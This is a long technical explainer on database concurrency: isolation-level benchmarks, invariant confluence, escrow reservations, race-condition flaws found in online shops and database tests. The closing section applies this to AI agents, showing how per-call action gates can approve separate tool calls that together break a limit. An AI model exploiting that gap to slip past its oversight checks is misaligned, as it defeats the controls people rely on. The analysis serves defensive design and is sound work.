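Cahill and colleagues ran SmallBank on Berkeley DB with a uniform mix of its five programs and no pauses between transactions. In the first test, commits did not wait for the disk, so most transactions took less than a millisecond. A small data set created moderate contention. With 20 threads, SSI had about ten times the throughput of two-phase locking. SSI's total abort rate was slightly higher than that of locking or plain snapshot isolation.

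When commits waited for the disk, transactions took 10 to 20 milliseconds and the three methods performed about equally up to 5 threads. At 10 threads, deadlocks began to slow locking. SSI aborted noticeably more transactions than in the first test, but lost little throughput compared with snapshot isolation because the disk was the bottleneck.

The third test used ten times as much data, so conflicts were rare. Locking and snapshot isolation performed almost identically, and SSI was 10–15% slower than both. Most of that loss came from false positives, many of which occurred because Berkeley DB locks whole pages. Every transaction reads the root page of an index, so an update to that page conflicts with every concurrent transaction. Cahill and colleagues expected a system that tracks single rows to avoid these conflicts.

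PostgreSQL tracks single rows in tables, although its 2012 version locked index entries by the page. In a small test with equal numbers of updates and full-table scans, Ports and Grittner found that tracking reads added 10–20% processor overhead, before the savings from their read-only refinements. They then ran a version of TPC-C with an added credit check, because the standard TPC-C produces no anomalies under snapshot isolation. With all data in memory, SSI was 5% slower than snapshot isolation. With a larger database on disk, they could not distinguish the two in performance, and fewer than 0.25% of transactions failed.

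Their last test, RUBiS, simulates an auction site on which 85% of transactions only read:

| Method | Requests per second | Serialization failures |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation | 435 | 0.004% |
| SSI | 422 | 0.03% |
| Two-phase locking | 208 | 0.76% |

On RUBiS, SSI was 3% slower than snapshot isolation and about twice as fast as locking. RUBiS suits SSI well because queries that list current bids constantly conflict with new bids. Locking makes one wait for the other, while SSI rarely finds two such conflicts in a row.

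These results come from people who built the systems they measured. Ports and Grittner compared SSI with their own simple locking implementation, rather than one a vendor had tuned for years, and the hardware dates from 2012 or earlier. The low-contention SmallBank test shows that locking can match snapshot isolation when few transactions compete. The large gaps appear when transactions often read what others are writing.

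Application repairs vary more in how much they reduce throughput. Alomari, Cahill and colleagues (2008), in *The Cost of Serializability on Platforms That Use Snapshot Isolation*, tested them on one open-source and one commercial database. Some reduced throughput by only a few percent, but others by up to 60% under high contention. A badly chosen repair can therefore reduce throughput far more than SSI did in the PostgreSQL tests, although the systems and workloads differ too much for a direct comparison. The PostgreSQL documentation similarly weighs the overhead of monitoring and restarts at the serializable level against the blocking that explicit locks cause, in a passage that Mullane quoted to the database's developers in *Overhead cost of Serializable Snapshot Isolation*.

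None of these tests covers a database spread over many machines, where even checking for conflicts requires messages between them. According to Brooker (2024), snapshot isolation helps such systems scale because the database does not coordinate transactions that update different keys. In return, the application avoids concurrent updates to the same key. Alice's and Bob's transactions update different keys, so preventing their write skew requires some of the coordination that snapshot isolation avoids.

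### Conditions for the guarantee

Every transaction that reads or writes data covered by the rule must run at the serializable level. Suppose Alice's transaction is serializable and Bob's runs at PostgreSQL's repeatable read level. SSI tracks dependencies only between serializable transactions, so it finds no pivot and both commit. The PostgreSQL Wiki gives the same warning for a rule that only a project manager can lead a project. One transaction assigns a person to lead a project while another removes that person's manager status, and if either runs at a level other than serializable, both can commit.

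Locking has the same weakness. If Bob's transaction runs at read committed, it counts two doctors and releases its read locks immediately. Alice's transaction then takes x off call and commits without waiting for a lock, and Bob's changes y based on the old count. A single program with the wrong setting, or a manual session that uses the default level, can therefore break a rule that every other program follows.

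The second condition is that the application retries an aborted transaction from its first read. If it kept the old count and repeated only the update, Bob's retry would take the last doctor off the shift. The retry needs a new snapshot, a new count and a new decision. The Wiki recommends a general mechanism that recognizes serialization failures and retries the transactions, because even identical sequences of commands can fail at different points. This can happen because PostgreSQL places index entries with equal keys partly at random, which affects the pages each transaction reads and locks.

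An immediate retry may still fail if one of the transactions involved is using two-phase commit, which is unrelated to two-phase locking despite the similar name. In two-phase commit, a transaction first guarantees that it can commit and then waits for a final instruction. PostgreSQL can't abort the transaction while it waits, even if it is the pivot, so it has to abort another one. Retries of that other transaction may run into the same conflict until the waiting transaction finishes.

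Finally, the program must do nothing irreversible before the commit succeeds. If Bob's program tells him he has the night off as soon as it updates his row, a later abort restores the row, but Bob may already have made plans. The same applies to programs that only read, since SSI can abort a report after it has returned rows to the user. If a clerk reads a batch total from the screen and takes the money to the bank before the report commits, an abort may still invalidate that total. A deferrable report avoids this problem because SSI cannot abort it once it has a safe snapshot.

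## Preserving an invariant without full serializability

An application needs only its own invariants to hold, and some non-serializable histories, like the swap of 3 and 5, can preserve them. A database that allowed such histories could make fewer transactions wait or restart, but it would need information beyond a record of reads and writes.

### The limit for a scheduler that sees only reads and writes

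Kung and Papadimitriou (1979), in *An Optimality Theory of Concurrency Control for Databases*, worked out how much a scheduler can allow given the information it has. They measured this by the set of histories the scheduler lets through without delaying any step. The scheduler has to be safe for every application consistent with its information, because that information doesn't show which one is running.

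Suppose a scheduler is given the items each transaction reads and writes, but not what the transactions compute or what the invariant is. Kung and Papadimitriou proved that the largest set of histories it can safely allow is the set of serializable ones. In their proof, an adversary takes any non-serializable history and chooses an invariant and programs with the given reads and writes, such that each program preserves the invariant when run alone but the history breaks it.

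Write skew shows how the adversary does it. Transaction 1 reads x and y and writes x, and transaction 2 reads both and writes y. The adversary chooses programs that write down, as text, everything they have read. If x and y start as the letters a and b, transaction 1 writes the string f(a, b) into x. The possible results are:

| History | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| transaction 1, then 2 | f(a, b) | g(f(a, b), b) |
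| transaction 2, then 1 | f(a, g(a, b)) | g(a, b) |
| write skew | f(a, b) | g(a, b) |

The adversary chooses the invariant "x and y hold values that some sequence of serial runs could have produced from a and b". Both transactions are correct, because adding one more run to a serial sequence gives another serial sequence. But write skew breaks the invariant. In any serial sequence that includes both transactions, the string written last contains the other transaction's string, but after write skew neither string contains the other.

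The same construction works for every non-serializable history, since Kung and Papadimitriou define a history as serializable if it leaves the same strings as some serial history. Conversely, two histories that leave the same strings have the same result whatever the programs compute, so serializable histories are always safe.

The invariant in this proof is artificial, and no hospital or bank would have it. But a scheduler with no statement of the invariant can't rule it out. With other amounts of information, the limit moves:

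| Information the scheduler has | Histories it can safely allow |
|---|---|
| the number of steps in each transaction | serial |
| also the items each step reads and writes | serializable |
| also what each step computes | weakly serializable |
| also the invariant | all that preserve the invariant |

A history is weakly serializable if, from any starting state, it ends in a state that some serial sequence of the transactions could also reach. That sequence may repeat or omit transactions. In the paper's example, transaction 1 adds 1 to x and then doubles it, and transaction 2 adds 1 to x. If transaction 2 runs between the two steps of transaction 1, the result is 2(x + 2). The strings match no serial run, but the number is the same as if transaction 2 had run first.

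These limits concern only which histories are safe, not how long a scheduler takes to decide. Kung and Papadimitriou warn that the best scheduler for a given amount of information may be too slow to be practical.

### Non-interference

One way to use the invariant is to start with a proof that the program is correct. The proof relies on certain facts at each point between the program's reads and writes. If no concurrent write can make any of those facts false, a condition called non-interference, the proof still holds when other transactions run at the same time.

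Here is the on-call program for doctor d and shift s, with the facts it relies on in braces:

    { every shift has at least one doctor on call }
    n := number of doctors on call for shift s
    if n >= 2:
        { someone other than d is on call for shift s }
        set the status of d for shift s to "reserve"
    { every shift has at least one doctor on call }

The middle fact follows from the count, and it is all the program needs in order to take d off the shift safely. Let A be this fact in Alice's transaction ("someone other than Alice is on call on Monday night") and B the same fact in Bob's. Non-interference requires that Bob's write keep A true:

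    {A and B} set Bob's status to "reserve" {A}

This claim is false. If only Alice and Bob are on call, A is true because of Bob and B is true because of Alice. Bob's write then leaves nobody other than Alice on call, which makes A false. The claim about Alice's write is false for the same reason.

A transaction that puts Carol on call for Monday night can only help A, and one that takes a doctor off the Tuesday shift doesn't affect it. The analysis finds only one conflict that matters, between two doctors leaving the same shift, so Carol's transaction doesn't have to wait as it would with range locks.

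Kung and Papadimitriou describe a scheduling rule, due to Leslie Lamport, that applies the same idea while transactions run. The scheduler grants a step only if it would not falsify a fact that another transaction relies on at that moment. If Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call and both have counted, the scheduler can grant neither write, so it must roll one transaction back. If Carol is also on call, Alice's write leaves B true, so the scheduler can let both doctors leave. The read-write conflict test rejects this case even though it is harmless.

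### Conditions for each isolation level

A developer who can't change the scheduler can still use non-interference to choose an isolation level. Arthur Bernstein, Lewis and Lu addressed the problem that non-serializable histories are not guaranteed to be correct for every application in *Semantic conditions for correctness at different isolation levels* (2000). (Arthur Bernstein is not the Philip Bernstein of the 1987 textbook.) *Correct execution of transactions at different isolation levels* (Lu, Bernstein and Lewis, 2004) adds that many applications seem to run correctly at the lower levels in practice.

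The conditions themselves appear in an earlier paper by Bernstein, Gerstl and colleagues, *Using Transaction Semantics to Increase Performance*. They replace serializability with "semantic correctness". The history must start and end in states that satisfy the invariant, and the final state must reflect the combined intended results of the committed transactions. After several deposits and withdrawals, for instance, the balance must equal the initial value plus the deposits minus the withdrawals. The second requirement is needed because a balance can satisfy the invariant even when a deposit has been lost.

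At every level, the writes of other transactions must not falsify a transaction's postcondition, which is the statement of what it is supposed to have achieved. The levels differ in what else those writes must leave true. The last three columns apply the conditions to a deposit that reads a balance and writes back a larger one, to the on-call program, and to the program that adds a job task under the eight-hour cap:

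| Level | What other transactions' writes must also leave true | Deposit | On-call | Job tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | the result of every read | fails | fails | fails |
| Read committed with first-committer-wins | the result of every read, except of items the transaction later writes | passes | fails | fails |
| Repeatable read (locking) | the result of every query, unless the other transaction tries to update or delete a row the query returned | passes | passes | fails |
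| Snapshot isolation | the facts relied on at the first write, unless the two write sets overlap or one transaction only reads | passes | fails | fails |

The exceptions correspond to the protection each level already provides. Under locking repeatable read, Bob's transaction has to wait to update a row that Alice's query returned, so the developer doesn't need to prove anything about that update. Inserting a new job task doesn't update an existing row, so the exception does not cover it.

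The exception for read-only transactions under snapshot isolation shows how semantic correctness differs from serializability. A report changes nothing and reads a snapshot that satisfies the invariant, so the condition exempts it. Serializability would still require the report to fit into one serial order with the updates.

Bernstein and colleagues also built a scheduler on this principle into a commercial database, CA-Open Ingres. It splits a transaction into steps and releases ordinary locks after each one. Between steps, it keeps "assertional" locks on the items mentioned in the facts the next step relies on, and a precomputed table lists which steps could falsify which facts. On a workload based on TPC-C, response times improved by up to 80% compared with two-phase locking. The gains came when many transactions competed for locks or some ran long, and some of the tests added three seconds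 of simulated computing to certain transactions. However, other transactions can see a step's results before the whole transaction commits, so the system can no longer simply restore the old values after a failure. Programmers have to write a compensating step for each ordinary one.

### Rely-guarantee proofs

Checking each program's facts against every other program's writes again takes on the order of n² comparisons for n programs. Rely-guarantee proofs reduce this work by giving each transaction two summaries. The rely condition describes the changes that others may make while the transaction runs. The guarantee describes the changes that the transaction may make itself. The proof then has three parts:

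1. The transaction is correct as long as all other changes stay within its rely condition.
2. Its own changes stay within its guarantee.
3. Every change that its guarantee permits is also permitted by the rely conditions of the others.

For the on-call program, a suitable rely condition is "nobody else takes a doctor off shift s". The program's guarantee is "this transaction takes at most doctor d off shift s, and only after counting two or more". The first two parts hold. The third fails when two doctors leave the same shift, because each transaction's guarantee allows it to take a doctor off the shift, which the other's rely condition forbids. If many programs share a rely condition, a developer can check a new program against that condition without redoing the existing proofs.

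*Alone Together* adapts this method to weak isolation by making the isolation level a parameter of the proof. The level determines which changes by other transactions become visible, and when. The paper's example is the new-order program from TPC-C. It reads the district's next order number, increments it, and inserts an order with that number and one line for each item requested. The order also records a line count, which must match the number of lines stored under its order number.

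Suppose two runs at read committed both read 2 as the next number. One inserts order 2 with two lines, increments the counter and commits. The other then inserts its own order 2 with three lines. Five lines now carry the number 2, which matches neither order's line count. Each run is correct only if no other run uses its number, and read committed does not ensure that. Both increments of the counter survive, so checking for lost writes would not reveal the problem. Snapshot isolation would abort one of the runs, because both write the district's row.

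Few application developers would write such proofs by hand, so the paper also describes a tool that looks for the weakest isolation level at which each transaction still preserves the invariants. The tool translates the database operations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be true.

### Invariant confluence

In a database spread over many machines, the question is often whether transactions need to communicate at all. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) say that transactions coordinate whenever one's progress depends on another running at the same time. Locks, validation and the first-committer-wins test are all examples. Coordination takes longer when the machines are farther apart. They calculated that if every commit needs agreement between servers in Virginia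 and Oregon, the message delay alone limits conflicting transactions to about 12 per second.

In their model, each transaction runs on its own copy of the data and commits if the result satisfies the invariant. The copies later exchange changes, and a merge operation combines them. A set of transactions is **invariant confluent** for an invariant I if merging two states that satisfy I always produces a state that satisfies I. This definition covers only pairs of states that have a common ancestor and were reached through transactions and merges that kept I true at every step.

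The theorem is that a system can have all four of these properties if and only if its transactions are invariant confluent:

- Every copy satisfies I at all times.
- A transaction commits unless it chooses to abort or would violate I on its own copy.
- Copies that can communicate eventually agree.
- No transaction coordinates with another.

If the transactions are confluent, the system can check each one locally and merge later, because by definition no merge produces an invalid state. For the converse, suppose two valid states S1 and S2 have a common ancestor but an invalid merge. Suppose also that two servers lose their connection, and one runs the transactions that lead to S1 while the other runs those that lead to S2. Neither server can detect whether the other is running transactions, so each has to commit, as it would if it were alone. When the connection returns, the servers have to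 merge their copies, and the result violates I. To avoid this, the system must give up one of the four properties.

Suppose an account has a balance of 100 that must stay at or above 0, and the database merges copies by adding up the changes made on each. Deposits of 30 and 20 on separate copies give 130 and 120, and the merged balance is 150. Concurrent deposits can never break the rule, since each one only raises the balance. Withdrawals of 60 and 70 give 40 and 30, which are both valid, but the merged balance is 100 − 60 − 70 = −30. So withdrawals need coordination to preserve this rule, but deposits don't. If the rule were an upper limit, deposits would need coordination instead of withdrawals.

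The on-call program also fails. If both doctors start on call, one copy reaches "only Bob" and the other "only Alice", and merging them leaves nobody on call. Bailis and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which two transactions remove different users from a database that must always have at least one.

Some of the rules a database can enforce by itself need no coordination for certain operations. Two servers can assign unique ID numbers without coordinating if each has its own range, but they can't safely let users choose their own numbers, because both might accept number 5. Adding a row with a foreign key is safe, but deleting the row it refers to is not, unless the deletion also removes every row that refers to it.

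#### TPC-C without distributed locking

The TPC-C benchmark defines twelve consistency rules, and Bailis and colleagues found that ten are invariant confluent for its transactions. Most of these ten require a stored total to match the records it summarizes. For example, a warehouse's sales total must equal the sum of its districts' sales. A database can keep these rules by making related changes visible together. The other two rules require order numbers to be sequential within each district. Assigning these numbers is also the step that went wrong in the new-order example above.

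To limit coordination to that step, the team gave each order a temporary unique number during processing. Just before commit, the server that held the district's counter assigned the final number and recorded which temporary number it matched, so no lock had to span several machines.

On eight servers, this design reached 640,000 new-order transactions per second. Two-phase locking in the same prototype leveled off at 40,000, or at 87,000 when the team spread the load over more warehouses. Making every transaction span several servers reduced the new design's throughput by 29% and locking's by more than 90%. On 200 servers, the new design processed 12.7 million transactions per second, about 25 times the best previous result the team knew of. The team did not test locking at that size because of the cost.

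The comparison favors the new design in some respects. The same team wrote both versions, the locking was a textbook implementation, and all data was in memory. The figures cover only the new-order transaction, and the test left out the pauses the benchmark prescribes between a user's requests. Still, a sixteenfold difference on the same eight machines is hard to explain by tuning alone.

Confluence protects only the rules that someone has stated. If a developer forgets one, the system may break it without warning, and Bailis and colleagues recommend serializable transactions to anyone who can't be sure the list is complete. Their survey suggests that rules are easy to leave out. In nine of fourteen other benchmarks, the transactions touched no declared integrity constraint, and the researchers thought these benchmarks were probably underspecified.

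### Reservations

Withdrawals from a limited quantity are not confluent, but they can still run concurrently. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) lets a transaction set aside the amount it may need, leaving the rest available to others. The name comes from the practice of holding part of an account balance for a particular purpose.

Suppose a budget is 10, of which 9 is spent, and two transactions each want to spend 1. If each expense is a new row, both can commit under snapshot isolation, like the two job tasks, and spending reaches 11. With escrow, the database keeps the remaining amount in one field and stores three numbers for it:

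- inf, the lowest value the field could have, over all combinations of commits and aborts by the transactions now running;
- val, its value if they all commit;
- sup, the highest value it could have.

The system grants a request only if inf would stay at or above 0:

| Event | inf | val | sup |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| transaction 1 reserves 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| transaction 2 asks for 1; inf would be −1, so the system refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
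| either: transaction 1 commits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| or: transaction 1 aborts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After its reservation, transaction 1 relies only on a unit being set aside for it. Other transactions can reserve only from what is left, so none can make that untrue, and non-interference holds by construction. More generally, if the system keeps spending plus all open reservations within the budget, any set of transactions can commit in any order without exceeding the limit.

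The method improves on locking when there is enough for everyone. In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 units in stock. One transaction reserves 50 units, and another reserves 20 while the first is still running. Under locking, the second would have to wait. The second reservation also requires that at least 30 units remain. When the first transaction asks for 20 more, the system refuses, because the stock might then fall to 10. A third transaction is bringing in 30 units, but these raise only sup and val until it commits, so nobody can reserve them before their arrival is certain.

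The same method works for the hospital if each shift has a field that counts how many more doctors can leave, which is the number on call minus 1. With two doctors on call, the field is 1, so Alice's transaction reserves the only available departure and the system refuses Bob's. With five on call, four doctors can leave at the same time, whereas the shared-row repair described earlier would let only one of those concurrent transactions commit under first-committer-wins. As with that repair, every program that changes a doctor's status has to use the field.

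Reservations can also last much longer than locks. A clerk can reserve goods, quote the customer a price and wait for an answer while other clerks sell the rest of the stock. A transaction can reserve more than it uses, and the system returns the unused part when the transaction commits. A program can also have the system save a reservation to disk immediately, so that nobody else can take the goods while the database recovers from a crash.

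Near the limit, the method can refuse requests unnecessarily. The system refuses transaction 2 even though transaction 1 might still abort, which would leave the last unit unspent unless transaction 2 tried again. O'Neil considered making refused requests wait instead. But two transactions could then each wait for an amount the other holds, and detecting this kind of deadlock is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. He preferred to report the refusal and let the program or the clerk decide. He expected such cases to be rare in most businesses, but not in airline reservations.

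#### Dividing the quantity in advance

A single field still requires every request to reach the server that holds it. Bailis and colleagues point out that a system can instead divide the quantity among servers beforehand. A balance of $100 on five servers becomes five shares of $20, and each server can pay out its own share without contacting the others. If no server exceeds its share, total withdrawals can't exceed $100. The system has replaced one rule about the total with five stricter rules, each of which a single server can check.

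The stricter rules refuse some requests that the original rule would allow. Suppose the budget of 10 is divided into two shares of 5, and the first server has spent 5 and the second 4. If both requests for 1 arrive at the first server, it refuses both, although the total budget has room for one. The remaining unit stays unused unless a request reaches the second server or the unit is transferred to the first, which again requires the servers to coordinate.

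A larger request can fail on every server even when the account holds enough to cover it. If each of the five servers has paid out $15, the account still holds $25, but no server can pay $6 by itself. When none of k servers can pay a request for a whole number of dollars a, the account can still hold up to k(a − 1) dollars. A server that loses its connection also keeps its share, so the others can't spend that money until it reconnects.

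## How often deployed applications break their own rules

Researchers constructed most of the histories above as illustrations. Several studies have looked for the same failures in real applications and found many, though few were textbook write skew. In one audit of online shops, most flaws came from programs that checked a rule in one transaction and wrote in another, a mistake that no isolation level can fix.

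### Rules checked in application code

Web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails let developers declare rules in the application instead of the database. *Feral Concurrency Control* (Bailis et al., 2015) calls these application-level mechanisms "feral". It studies Rails in depth and surveys six other frameworks. In Rails, a validation states a condition that a record must meet, such as a user having a unique name. An association links records, such as an employee to a department.

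The framework enforces such rules with ordinary reads and writes, so two requests can interleave. If two people sign up as Kim at the same moment, neither request finds an existing Kim, so both add one to the table. This history has the same form as the one with the job tasks.

An orphaned record can arise in a similar way. Transaction 1 finds department x and adds employee y to it. Transaction 2 finds that x has no employees (condition Q) and deletes it:

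    r1[x] r2[Q] w1[insert y to Q] w2[delete x] c1 c2

This is write skew too, and it leaves the employee in a department that doesn't exist. A unique key declared in the database would prevent the duplicate, and a foreign key would prevent the orphaned employee record.

Bailis and colleagues analysed the Ruby code to find which declared rules were invariant confluent, so their study covers only rules that programmers wrote down.

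### Twelve online shops

In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) looked for unwritten rules instead. They installed 12 popular packages for running an online shop and logged the database commands while placing ordinary orders. Their tool then searched the log for dependency cycles that could appear if the same web requests ran concurrently. It treated each request as a unit, even if the request used several transactions.

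The tool reported a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per package. Restricting the search to columns that mattered for a chosen rule cut the median to 37. Warszawski and Bailis tried the attacks by hand, sending requests in quick succession, and checked that no serial run could produce the same result. They confirmed 22 flaws, and Spree was the only package with none.

| Rule | How an attacker breaks it | Flaws |
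|---|---|---|
| Stock never goes below zero and matches the orders | places several orders at once | 9 |
| Nobody uses a voucher beyond its limit | spends it in several checkouts at once | 8 |
| The charge matches the goods in the order | adds an item during checkout | 5 |

In 17 of the 22 cases, the cause was the scope of the transaction. Many databases run each command as its own transaction unless the program groups them. If a request checks the stock with one command and reduces it with another, a second request can run between the two, even under serializable execution. Magento's developers tried to prevent this by locking the stock row before changing it, but the program checked the stock before that transaction began. The on-call program had the same weakness when it relied on the count shown on Bob's web page.

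The other five flaws, four lost updates and one phantom, came from the isolation level. By Warszawski and Bailis's analysis, snapshot isolation would stop the lost updates, and serializable isolation would stop all five.

So at most one of the 22 resembles write skew under snapshot isolation. The choice of rules partly explains this. A stock level or a voucher's use count is typically one number in one row, so two transactions that change it have overlapping write sets. The study provides little evidence about rules that span rows, like the on-call rule.

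Some packages avoided particular flaws through simple coding patterns. Three read the cart once and computed both the charge and the list of goods from that read, so an item added later appeared in neither. Spree checked each voucher before marking it as used, again afterwards, and once more near the end of checkout. Anomalies could still occur between the checks, but the checkout then failed. Warszawski and Bailis doubt that the developers intended all of these protections.

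More than two million websites used the packages, but Warszawski and Bailis did not show how many of those sites were vulnerable. They attacked only their own copies, since attacking real shops could be a crime. Shop owners may have fixed the code or raised the isolation level, although the researchers found no documentation advising this. For eight of the flaws, the team added a 200-millisecond network delay between the application and its database to make overlaps easier to produce.

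Users had already reported four of the flaws because of corrupted data, which is some evidence that they cause harm even without an attacker. One Magento user, running 18 copies of the shop's front end, described a product whose stock had reached −14. Developers had confirmed seven of the reported flaws by the time of publication, but OpenCart's developer closed both reports about OpenCart, and Broadleaf's developers preferred to allow concurrent voucher use rather than let checkouts fail.

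### Hand-written coordination

Developers sometimes see the danger and write their own locks or validation steps around database operations. In *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the results ad hoc transactions. They note that a developer who knows how the application accesses its data can sometimes get better performance under contention than a general mechanism would.

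*Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* examines 91 ad hoc transactions, which developers coordinate by hand, in eight open-source web applications. Every application had some, and 71 of the 91 were in critical functions such as checkout and payment. The paper reports 53 correctness issues, of which developers confirmed 33. These figures cover only code that developers had already chosen to coordinate by hand, so they can't be applied to web transactions in general. They suggest that noticing a race is much easier than fixing it. In the shop study, for example, Broadleaf's hand-written cart lock worked, but the cart rule could still be broken because of an error in the checkout code.

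The problem occurs across languages and frameworks. Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2022) draw on 157 known races between web requests, from applications written with PHP, Perl, Python, C#, Java, Ruby on Rails and Node.js.

### The Flexcoin theft

Flexcoin, a Canadian Bitcoin company, closed in March 2014 after losing 896 bitcoins, worth about $600,000 according to DW's *Flexcoin falls to hacker heist* (2014). In a statement quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Bitcoin bank Flexcoin shuts down after attackers loot 570000 from hot wallet* (2014), the company blamed a flaw in the code that handled transfers between users. The attacker sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins out of an account, and the transfers went through before the balances were updated. By repeating this through several accounts, the attacker built up a large balance and withdrew it.

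Warszawski and Bailis describe a version of this failure with two requests. Each request reads a balance of $100 and withdraws $99, so $198 leaves the account. Snapshot isolation would prevent this if each request were a single transaction.

The account of the theft comes from Flexcoin, and Hacking Distributed's *Another one bites the dust Flexcoin* (2014) says only that someone "allegedly" hacked in. Flexcoin's description fits either a lost update or a transfer split across several transactions, so it doesn't establish which mistake the programmers made. Warszawski and Bailis overstate the loss when they write that all users lost their coins. According to Flexcoin's statement, the thief emptied the online wallet but couldn't reach coins in offline storage.

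### Inferring cycles from outside the database

Application studies usually assume that the database provides its stated isolation level, but it may not. A tester who sees only the results of reads and writes can't directly observe the order in which the database created versions. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) describes a tool that works around this limit with carefully chosen data.

In Elle's most informative test, each item is a list. A transaction can read the whole list or append a number to it, and no number appears twice in the test. If a read returns [6, 3], the transaction that appended 6 came before the one that appended 3. All three kinds of dependency edge follow from such reads:

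- A read that returns [6, 3] saw the version written by the transaction that appended 3 (write-read).
- The transaction that appended 3 overwrote the version ending in 6 (write-write).
- A different read that returned only [6] must come before the append of 3 (anti-dependency).

In an example of write skew, transaction 1 reads y as empty and appends 1 to x, while transaction 2 reads x as empty and appends 2 to y. Later reads return x = [1] and y = [2]. Each transaction missed the other's append, so there are anti-dependencies in both directions and Elle reports the cycle. The types of edges in a cycle also show which isolation level the database has violated. A cycle of only write-write and write-read edges violates read committed, while a cycle with exactly one anti-dependency violates snapshot isolation.

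Ordinary values give less information about the order of writes. If one transaction sets x to 6 and another sets it to 3, a later read of 3 doesn't show whether 6 came before it. Search conditions are even harder to analyze. In an example from Jepsen (2026), a query for even numbers returns nothing. It may have run before item x existed or while x was 1, and each possibility gives a different graph. Duplicate users and job tasks are therefore much harder to test for than write skew on existing rows.

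Elle is sound in theory, meaning the anomalies it reports really occurred, but its software can have bugs. In October 2026 Jepsen released a fix for a "major safety bug" in the Elle test that uses overwritten values.

### Databases below their stated level

Jepsen runs randomly generated transactions against real databases, often while cutting network links or killing processes. Some of its findings need no such faults.

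In April 2025 Jepsen reported that multi-server clusters of Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL, a hosted database service, appeared to allow the long fork at the repeatable read level, which is supposed to provide snapshot isolation. In one case Jaffray analyzed, one reader saw a new value in row 89 but not the one in row 90, and another saw the reverse. The behavior occurred in healthy clusters running versions from 13.15 to 17.4.

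AWS replied that transactions can become visible in a different order on the primary server and on its replicas. No data is lost or corrupted, and single-zone deployments aren't affected. But a program that reads from a replica can get a combination of commits that never existed on the primary.

MariaDB Galera Cluster fell further short of its documented isolation level, which is between repeatable read and serializable. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) found lost updates in healthy three-node clusters. In one test, a transaction read item 468, found nothing and appended 3, while another appended 6. Later reads began [6, 3], so the second transaction had changed the item between the first one's read and its write. Every few minutes, a transaction also missed a commit that the database had acknowledged before the transaction began. All the reported issues were unresolved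 when the analysis came out in March 2026. Kingsbury had found in 2015 that Galera's designers deliberately left out first-committer-wins.

In 2020 Jepsen found that even at the serializable level, some concurrent inserts and updates in PostgreSQL 12.3 could miss each other's effects. The bug was apparently as old as PostgreSQL's serializable snapshot isolation. TiDB, a distributed database, lost updates in a 2019 test because it automatically retried conflicting transactions by reapplying their old writes, without rereading the data or recomputing what to write. Datomic Pro, by contrast, appeared to provide stronger guarantees between transactions than its makers claimed.

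A 2026 report of an anomaly in PostgreSQL turned out to be a false alarm. Kingsbury's *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* described two transactions in version 18.4 that each missed the other's write. Andrey Borodin noticed that the test did not explicitly run its single-operation transactions at the serializable level. The anomaly disappeared when Kingsbury set that level for the whole session.

The investigation did uncover other suspected gaps, and Borodin proposed patches for them. One involves savepoints, which let a program undo part of a transaction and continue. If PostgreSQL raises a serialization error after a savepoint, the program can roll back to the savepoint and commit anyway. Another involves an insert command that first checks for an existing row with the same key. The command leaves no SIREAD lock on that row, so PostgreSQL can miss an anti-dependency if the command then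 writes nothing.

### Timing and base rates

Most tests of an application send one request at a time, so they can't produce any of these anomalies. In normal use the chance depends on how often requests overlap. Suppose that requests for the same row arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, and that each leaves a gap of w seconds between its check and its write. The chance that another request arrives during a given gap is

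    1 − e^(−λw)

If 20 milliseconds pass between an application's read and its write, the chance that another request arrives in that gap is about 1 in 4 million for a voucher used once a day and about 4% for a product ordered twice a second. A busy shop could therefore routinely corrupt its stock count without anyone attacking it.

An attacker can send two requests together, which makes them likely to overlap, and try again if they don't. PortSwigger's *Smashing the state machine* describes synchronized requests as the typical way to overrun a limit. Warszawski and Bailis's attacks need only the shop's public interface. A chance of 1 in 4 million in ordinary use therefore doesn't protect a valuable voucher from an attacker.

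Database tests also create far more contention than most applications do. Kingsbury's misconfigured PostgreSQL test produced an anomaly about every 20 seconds, but it ran with a concurrency setting of 30 and no pauses for human users, so the same rate can't be assumed for a hospital roster.

None of these studies measured how often live applications break a rule. The shop study counts flaws in packages chosen for their popularity, and the 157 request races are known cases with no matching count of code that works. Jepsen says its tests can find errors but can't prove correctness, and the databases it has tested are not a random sample.

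Known incidents probably undercount the failures, because most leave little trace. A lost deposit produces no error message and leaves a balance that looks normal. Even an attack consists of requests that are ordinary except for their timing. A company could regularly check its data for broken rules, but it would first have to write the rules down. Even then, a negative stock count alone wouldn't show whether concurrency or an ordinary bug had caused it.

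## AI actions that are each allowed and together break a limit

Many AI agents have the same gap between checking a rule and acting on the result that Warszawski and Bailis found in online shops. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line, a database or a payment service. Because the model may choose badly, developers often add a gate, a checker separate from the agent that allows or denies each proposed action. If the gate decides before an action takes effect, other actions can take effect in between, so two actions can each pass the check and together break the rule.

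Gates that check AI actions one tool call at a time are common. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) names the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, Codex CLI and Claude Code among the products that work this way. Such products use lists of permitted commands, checks on the form of a request, permission prompts and human approval. Another kind of gate is a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules against each request.

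### The gate's check as a read from a snapshot

The parts of a gated system match the parts of a database transaction fairly closely:

| Database | Gated agents |
|---|---|
| transaction | an agent's task |
| invariant | the limit that the policy should protect |
| snapshot | the state the gate reads when it decides |
| commit | the moment the action takes effect |
| anti-dependency | the relation from a check that read a total to another action that changed it |

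A task can contain many tool calls, and an approval gate usually checks each call separately. This makes no difference when a task is a single payment, but it matters when an agent reads data and acts on it several calls later.

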